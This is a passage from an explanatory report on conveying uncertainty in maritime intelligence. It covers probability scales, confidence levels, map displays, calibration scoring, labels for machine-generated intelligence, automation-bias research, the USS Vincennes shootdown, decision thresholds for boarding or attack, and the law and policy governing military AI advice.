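In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public used 100-point scales to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. When letter and number conflicted, the analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate than A5 but saw no clear difference in accuracy between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. They rated the grade with the better source as more trustworthy in all three pairs.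 A column headed "trust" could therefore make users give the source more weight than a column headed "accuracy" would.

The experiment also tested a smaller study's finding that mismatched grades make people less consistent. The analysts answered most questions twice, and their answers changed least for mildly mismatched grades such as A3, more for A5 and E1, and most for matching grades such as A1. The two studies disagree largely because they measured inconsistency differently. Matching grades tend to produce answers near 0 or 100, where errors tend to be small under the earlier measure but changes carry more weight under the newer one. When the researchers applied the newer measure to the earlier data, the original finding disappeared. It is therefore unclear whether A5 confuses people more than A1 does.

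Samet's proposal suits software because a program can calculate with a probability and store the source's record in a separate field. The program could still add letter and number ratings when it sends reports to NATO partners who expect them.

### Seven bands of probability

US intelligence agencies use a different scale for their conclusions. It comes from *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued for all the agencies.

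| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one of its two sets of terms. Analysts who mix them must explain that corresponding terms mean the same thing.

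Terms such as "likely" hide differences within a band and exaggerate them at its edges. Chances of 56 and 79 percent are both "likely", but 81 percent is "very likely". In the tanker example, the chance of a phantom ship ranged from 30 to 81 percent, so analysts with the same evidence could have written "unlikely" or "very likely". Software can avoid this by printing the number and its range beside the word.

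Analysts often don't use the scale, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The article calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. It also says that customers rarely need to know whether something is "likely" or "very likely". These complaints are fair when human analysts write the assessments, but a program that has already calculated a probability can add the matching term automatically.

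ICD 203 also directs analysts to describe how current their information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. They should separate evidence from assumptions, assess other plausible explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgment. They should also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a companion standard covers the sourcing of public and commercial information, which includes most ship-tracking data.

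### Can a claim be 99 percent likely with low confidence?

ICD 203 allows analysts to add a confidence level, such as "high confidence", but not in the same sentence as a probability. The rule exists because senior officials found the combination confusing, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff. The paper dates from 2019 and was restricted until 2024.

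The paper criticizes ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria. They all put source quality first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Many products seem to have used "moderate" by default.

The paper accepts a forecast that an invasion will "probably" happen, with moderate confidence. It considers "almost certainly", with low confidence, nonsensical. Probability theory mostly supports this view. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the values it could take after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is. For an analyst whose current probability is p, this means that

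chance of dropping to 50 percent or below ≤ (1 − p) ÷ 0.5

An analyst who is 99 percent confident in a judgment should see at most a 2 percent chance that new evidence will lower that confidence to 50 percent or less, so the analyst can't also expect the next satellite image to overturn the judgment. At 60 percent confidence, that chance can be as high as 80 percent, and "low confidence" can be a useful warning that the judgment may soon reverse.

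An analyst who writes "99 percent, low confidence" often doesn't believe the 99. Suppose a program reports 99 percent, but the analyst sees a 20 percent chance that its assumptions are wrong, in which case the claim is as likely to be false as true. The analyst's own probability is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89

and 89 percent is the figure to report.

A high probability with "low confidence" can make sense if "low confidence" refers only to how much evidence there is about a particular ship. If phantoms make up one in a hundred tracks, an analyst can be 99 percent sure that a new track belongs to a real ship before checking anything about it. To avoid the ambiguity, a system could drop the word "confidence" and instead show how far the probability moves under other reasonable assumptions and list the evidence about the ship itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a related idea in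 1976, with percentages for its judgments and letters for confidence in the sources, but later discontinued the experiment.

### Drawing doubt on a map

A dot looks equally precise whether the position behind it is a minute or a day old. A region around the dot can show ordinary measurement error. If the north–south and east–west errors are independent and normally distributed, each with typical size σ, the chance that the ship is within a distance r of the reported position is

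1 − e^(−r² ÷ 2σ²)

A circle around a ship's estimated position with a radius of one typical error (σ) contains the ship only 39 percent of the time. A 95 percent circle needs a radius of about 2.45σ, or 1.2 kilometres if σ is 0.5 kilometres. A map should therefore state what percentage its circles represent, and the circles should grow as the data age.

When two sources put the same ship 60 kilometres apart, the system should draw a separate 95 percent circle around each reported position and give each its own probability, so that a patrol knows where to look. The two circles together cover about nine square kilometres. A single circle large enough to include both would cover about 3,000 square kilometres, nearly all of it water where neither source places the ship.

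A map can't show every possibility as a point. A reported ship may not exist, and a ship that isn't broadcasting its position might be anywhere that no sensor has covered recently. The map can list "no ship" beside the possible positions, and shade areas where nobody has looked or a supplier has withheld the images.

| Display | Suits | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| One dot with a time | A fresh position that separate sources support | The position is old or in dispute |
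| A region | Random error, or movement since the last sighting | Sources contradict each other |
| Rival positions with probabilities | A possible false broadcast or wrong match | The true explanation is missing from the list |
| "Unknown" | Gaps in coverage | It covers so much of the map that users ignore it |

A busy map can't show all this for every ship. It could show a simple symbol for each one and open a fuller record when the user selects it.

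### Do the stated probabilities hold up?

The Brier score tests stated probabilities against what turned out to be true. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Then square the differences and average them:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose a program gives probabilities for 20 claims that ships were where they reported, and analysts later find out the truth. The program's Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

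| Stated probability | Claims | True | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |

The score is 4.90 ÷ 20 = 0.245, barely better than assigning 50 percent to every claim. The claims at 60 percent were well calibrated, but only seven of the ten claims at 90 percent were true. If the program had assigned 70 percent to those ten, its score would have improved to 0.225.

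Even then the program would be of little use. Of the 20 claims, 13 were true, so someone who gave every claim a 65 percent chance would have scored 0.2275, almost as well. That person would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which ships were misreporting. The program does little better, because the ships it rated at 90 percent were nearly as likely to be misreporting as those it rated at 60 percent.

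Ten claims are also too few to show that the program's 90 percent figures are wrong. Even if they were accurate, it would get seven or fewer of the ten right about 7 percent of the time by chance.

The claims that analysts can check are not a fair sample, because someone has to have observed the ship. Ships near friendly patrols are checked more often than silent ships in areas with no released images. A good peacetime score is also weak evidence of how well a system will perform once jamming starts. Separate scores for each region and for wartime are therefore worth calculating.

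The probability words in ICD 203 can be checked against outcomes, since "very likely" claims should come true 80 to 95 percent of the time. Confidence levels such as "moderate" can't be checked this way because nobody has defined how often a moderate-confidence claim should be true.

### Labels on machine-written intelligence

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, examined how to present AI findings to British officials, using interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials. The officials were cautious about these findings, but they trusted AI more to detect events than to explain their causes. They also trusted its findings more when other sources supported them, though another source adds little support if it relies on the same AIS (ship-tracking) track as the AI.

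Hughes and colleagues recommended standard wording to describe the limits of AI findings. They also proposed writing assessments that non-specialists could follow, providing technical details on request, and holding short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions.

By 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was distributing products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the details for each product, and the agency has not published the label's template.

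Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the label helps commanders and the president ask questions and understand the risk. The label shows what the machine did, but readers also need to know how often such products have been wrong. Whitworth also said a person may need to double-check a model's work on targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation. Ships' positions in a war zone could involve all three.

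In May 2026 Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said NGA was finalising a framework for how it uses and governs AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Bredenkamp said humans would stay in the loop on the decisions that matter most.

The CIA has produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, April 2026). The agency plans AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments and compare drafts with its analytic standards, according to Defense One (2026). Software could easily check whether a draft mixes the two sets of probability words or puts a confidence level in the same sentence as a probability, but it can't tell from the text whether "very likely" was the right term.

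NATO faces the same problem across 32 countries. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, says that allies who share AI-processed intelligence need to know whose model produced it, and with what training data, assumptions and confidence threshold. These would be useful additions to NGA's label. Lynch also wants one common AI model across the alliance. That would make reports easier to compare, but the model's mistakes would appear in every country's assessment, so agreement between allies would be weaker evidence.

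### A record for one suspect tanker

The record below describes the tanker from the Bayes' rule example, with more invented details. The ranges come from repeating the calculation with four sets of starting assumptions. The headline gives the conclusion that holds under all four sets, rather than the most probable explanation, a phantom, which does not hold under all of them.

| Field | Entry at 18:00 UTC |
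|---|---|
| Headline | Tanker X was almost certainly not at its reported position at 10:00 UTC. It is uncertain whether the ship exists. |
| Rival explanations | Phantom: 81% (range 30–81%)<br>Real ship broadcasting a false position: 18% (18–67%)<br>At its reported position: 1% (0.3–3%)<br>Displaced by area spoofing: under 0.1% (up to 0.5%) |
| Evidence for the ship | An AIS track on three websites. All three bought it from one shore station, so it counts as one report. |
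| Evidence against | A radar image shows empty water at the reported position. Radar misses about one ship of this size in 20.<br>The ship has no registry entry and no past voyages. |
| Evidence against area spoofing | Tracks of 11 nearby ships look normal. They came through the same shore station, which also makes a fault there less likely. |
| Conflict | The AIS track and the radar image contradict each other. The program has not averaged them. |
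| Age of data | Last AIS message: 17:55<br>Radar image: taken at 10:00, released at 16:00<br>A real ship at 12 knots could have moved 96 nautical miles since the image. |
| Not covered | The supplier has withheld images of an oil terminal 40 kilometres to the north. Status there: unknown. |
| Main assumptions | Before any checks, 1% of such tracks are phantoms and 4% are false positions from real ships. Both figures are guesses. |
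| Work by machines | A program compared the image with AIS and calculated the probabilities. A language model drafted the headline. An analyst checked the image at 16:30. |
| Past accuracy | Of 40 earlier "almost certain" claims with known outcomes, 37 were true (93%, against a stated 95–99%). |
| Change since last version | At 09:45 the record gave a 90% chance that the tanker was where it reported. The radar image and the registry search changed this. |
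| What would settle it | Trace the AIS signal to its transmitter and photograph what is there. A tanker would mean a false position, and an antenna on shore would point to a phantom.<br>If that isn't possible, get an image of the terminal. A silent tanker-sized hull there would raise the chance of a false position from 18% to 69%. |

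## How sure must people be before they act on the picture?

A naval officer or an insurer who reads a record like the one for Tanker X still has to decide what to do. The same estimate can justify a warning to shipping but not an attack, because a mistaken attack does far more harm. The decision also depends on how much people trust the estimate. Some rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias), while others reject advice that is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

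### Do people follow a machine when it is wrong?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reported an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

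People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after advice from the AI. Those with a moderate background did so 25 percent of the time, and those with the strongest background 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But they counted every changed answer, even when the advice was good. Participants had also got only about half of the practice rounds right, no better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

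*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in an easier round, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the survey group. Training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove it, partly because the survey group took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at the task, although the gap remained after adjusting for skill.

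The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that these trials were not excluded.

The cadets responded to stated confidence, changing their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions said the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when they said it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Both kinds of adviser were equally accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label that carried no information, though Kahn and colleagues treat their response as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying on such labels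 is sensible when they are accurate, but an overstated confidence score on a ship-tracking display could mislead trained officers more than untrained ones.

A ship-tracking analyst is also in a weaker position than the participants, who answered before seeing the advice. The analyst usually sees the machine's label, such as "dark", first.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found that serving military personnel were reluctant to act on information from AI rather than too trusting of it. The study tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's three authors, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information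 came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information.

This result does not show that the detail improved decisions, because willingness to approve strikes does not measure accuracy. Detail can persuade people even when it is false. An experiment also cannot reproduce months of routine use. *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports from Gaza that operators approved an AI system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong.

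Researchers know less about how analysts use a probability that a model states about its own answer. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, called this unclear and planned to interview analysts about it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. Surveys of trust don't show how an officer with a ship in sight would act on a model's stated probability of 81 percent.

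### The crew of the USS *Vincennes*

People can also misread correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, then the most advanced naval radar and missile system, recorded its own data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's reports.

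The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator received a military identification code and reported that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the receiver set to the airfield while the airliner flew on. In the last minute or so, crew members reported that the aircraft was speeding up and descending towards the ship.

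| | Aegis data at the moment of firing | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification code | Civilian only | Military and civilian |

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew under stress unconsciously distorted what it saw to fit the attack it expected. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the head of the US Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about the old number, he got an accurate description of the jet, which was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 timeline partly supports this, since it shows an operator briefly selecting the old number for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away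 at 448 knots. *The Vicennes incident* also examined swapped track numbers as a possible cause. The investigation ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share one number at the same time.

Several of the captain's reasons for firing were weak evidence. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, but an airliner's pilot might not have been listening to the distress channels, and Cox notes that the ship sent no warnings on air traffic control frequencies. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which fit both the airliner and a fighter with its radar off. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached that conclusion independently.

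Better information was available. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, but the console in front of his air-warfare adviser did, and the adviser never checked it. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but said nothing because he assumed the *Vincennes* had a better picture.

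Reviewers disagreed about whether the altitude error was decisive. Crowe thought it probably wasn't. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. They still judged that he had acted prudently on what he knew, and recommended no punishment.

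Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This account isn't quite right. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew did misreport what Aegis showed, but it also trusted one machine signal, the military code, too much.

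The false account also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

Crews have made similar mistakes since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that, unlike the *Vincennes* investigators, they found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information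 at hand.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a patrol is deciding whether to disable a tanker that may be breaking a blockade. Let p be the probability that it is. If the patrol acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and if it holds back, it makes a mistake with probability p. The average costs are

cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of wrongful action

cost of holding = p × cost of wrongful inaction

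Acting is better when its average cost is lower, which happens when

p > cost of wrongful action ÷ (cost of wrongful action + cost of wrongful inaction)

If wrongly disabling a ship is a loss of 20 units and wrongly letting one through is a loss of 5, the threshold for disabling a ship is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. The patrol can often find out more before deciding. The table assumes that looking further always settles the question, at a loss of 1 unit.

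| Probability | Act now | Hold | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 3.8 | 4.05 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |

With these costs, and a check that is always right, looking first is the best choice whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.95. Real checks are less reliable. At a probability of 0.7, holding has an average cost of 3.5. Looking first with a check that is right 90 percent of the time has an average cost of 1.95, including the cost of the check, so it is still much better than holding. If the check is right only 70 percent of the time, the average cost rises to 3.85, and the patrol would do better to hold.

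An estimate just above the threshold doesn't settle whether to act either. Suppose a program puts the probability at 0.81, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.81 acting is better by only 0.25 units, while at 0.6 it is worse by 5. If the patrol gives equal weight to 0.6, 0.81 and 0.9, the average is 0.77 and it should hold off. The program's figure justifies acting only if it is a fair average across the reasonable assumptions, and often it comes from just the first set someone entered.

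### Disputed costs, fatal delays and adversaries

The formula needs an estimate of how bad each outcome would be, which no sensor can supply. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) separates prediction, which infers missing data, from judgment, which sets the value of each outcome. It argues that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, makes the same argument.

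The tanker's owner, its crew and the blockading navy would all estimate the losses from a wrong decision differently. If the loss from wrongful inaction were 10 units instead of 5, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the loss from wrongful action were 45 instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. A commander who wants to act could choose the figures that allow it. Writing the figures down before a case arises makes that harder and lets superiors and lawyers challenge them.

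Delay can also be fatal. The year before the *Vincennes* incident, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Suppose that failing to stop a real attack costs 80 units, shooting at an innocent aircraft costs 20, and the probability of an attack is 0.7. Firing then costs 6 on average. A look costs 1, and if there is a one-in-ten chance that a real attack succeeds before it is finished, the total is

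1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 80 = 6.6

so firing is slightly better. The same reasoning rarely applies to a tanker, which a warship can follow for hours. With the earlier blockade costs, even a 50 percent chance that a guilty tanker escapes during the look gives a total of only 2.75, against 3.5 for holding and 6 for acting.

Waiting to fire only helps if someone uses the time to check the picture. Captain Rogers held fire for about a minute and a half while the aircraft closed from 20 nautical miles to 10, but his adviser didn't look at the altitude. Crews can decide in advance which quick checks to make before they fire.

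The third difficulty is that an adversary who knows the threshold can exploit it. A smuggler could keep its ship just below the level of suspicion that prompts a boarding. A forger could make a false track like that of the *Khat Shekan* suspicious enough to prompt an attack, or create a hundred phantom tracks and make a navy check each one. An article abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022) similarly predicts that data and judgment will become attractive targets for opponents.

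Secrecy helps a little, but it is better to use evidence that an attacker can fake only by giving up an advantage. The 1988 investigators noted that an attacker could fly in a civilian corridor and transmit a civilian code. They recommended telling Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft harmless if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. An attacker could exploit that rule too, but only by staying at a height that makes a surprise attack harder.

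### From a warning to an attack

Different uses of the same map have very different thresholds. The costs below are invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

| Use | Cost of wrongful action : wrongful inaction | Act above | What a wrongful action does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to shipping | 1 : 19 | 5% | Sends ships on a needless detour |
| Insurer's request for more evidence | 1 : 4 | 20% | Delays an honest owner |
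| Boarding | 4 : 6 | 40% | Endangers two crews and holds up a voyage |
| Attack | 95 : 5 | 95% | Kills people, spills oil or widens the war |

A sender can issue a warning of possible spoofing on weak evidence and withdraw it later. But false warnings do more harm as their number grows, because crews learn to ignore warnings.

An insurer's flag can become unjustified even if the software does not change. In the earlier example of ships that go silent, about a third of the alerts were right in peacetime, which is above the 20 percent threshold, but only 6 percent were right in wartime, which is well below it. Cancelling a ship's cover would harm an honest owner more than requesting documents would, so it needs a higher threshold.

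Boarding a ship also gathers information, since inspectors can check its name, papers and cargo. That makes boarding worthwhile at a fairly low probability. The inspection also shows whether the estimate was right, so the navy can use the result to check its program.

For an attack, the difficulty is showing that claims given 95 percent confidence are true 95 percent of the time. A program whose claims at that level were true only 90 percent of the time would still get 20 in a row right about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰).

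### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict sets duties that weighing harms against benefits can't override. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose.

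These rules cover fighting on land and attacks on land targets from the sea or air. For operations at sea, the protocol more generally requires all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian deaths and damage. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, although many states regard its main targeting rules as binding on everyone. In 2023 the US Defense Department revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

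The San Remo Manual of 1994 covers ships more directly. It is a restatement of the law by naval and legal experts, not a treaty. Under the manual:

- A belligerent must declare a blockade, notify all states, enforce it effectively and apply it impartially to ships of every state.
- Warships may visit and search a merchant ship outside neutral waters if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is subject to capture. If a search at sea is impossible or unsafe, they may divert the ship to a suitable area or port.
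- They may capture a merchant ship that they believe, on reasonable grounds, to be breaching a blockade.
- They may attack such a ship only if, after a warning, it clearly resists capture.

A neutral merchant ship can also lose its protection in other ways, such as by taking part in the fighting. But a high probability of blockade running is never enough on its own to justify an attack. The crew must first have a warning and a chance to stop, so the manual requires some form of direct check, however high the software's estimate is. The warning has to reach the right ship, which is harder when the ship's broadcast position is false.

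Neither text gives a probability for "reasonable grounds", "doubt" or "everything feasible". Feasibility depends on circumstances, so a navy with a patrol aircraft nearby has to do more to verify a target than a lone ship under fire does. A commander who skipped an available check, such as reading the altitude on the next console, would struggle to argue that nothing more was feasible.

Meeting the legal test permits an attack but does not require one. Shereshevsky argues that armed forces have often held back from lawful targets because they lacked the capacity to strike them all, and that AI removes this limit. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If 5 percent of the targets were mistakes, the human process would make five mistakes a year and the system more than 900.

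Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm passes a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

### What military AI policy leaves open

Existing policy is stricter about weapons than about the information that leads people to use them. The main US document, the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" as a number or a procedure. Because it concerns weapon systems, it offers little guidance on a map that only advises an officer. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems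 in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons because bias, system errors and speed can also distort human oversight of advisory software.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does cover advice. As Kahn and colleagues report, it asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so they can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias.

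NATO's 2021 principles for AI in defence call for AI that people can understand and trace, and that is tested for well-defined uses throughout its life. Read strictly, they would not let an ally rely on a ship tracker's peacetime accuracy after jamming starts. The principles leave it to NATO and its members to decide how much testing is enough.

None of these documents specifies how probable a claim must be before someone acts on it, how old the data may be, whether five websites repeating one source count as one report, or who decides how serious each kind of error would be. Kahn and colleagues point out that even a well-trained officer may have little choice if standing orders require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

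Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI in British intelligence work, with minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and a record of each system's biases. Under their proposal, the intelligence body that writes an assessment would still be responsible for checking the error rates of the AI it used. For ship tracking, those error rates would need to be measured under jamming and spoofing.
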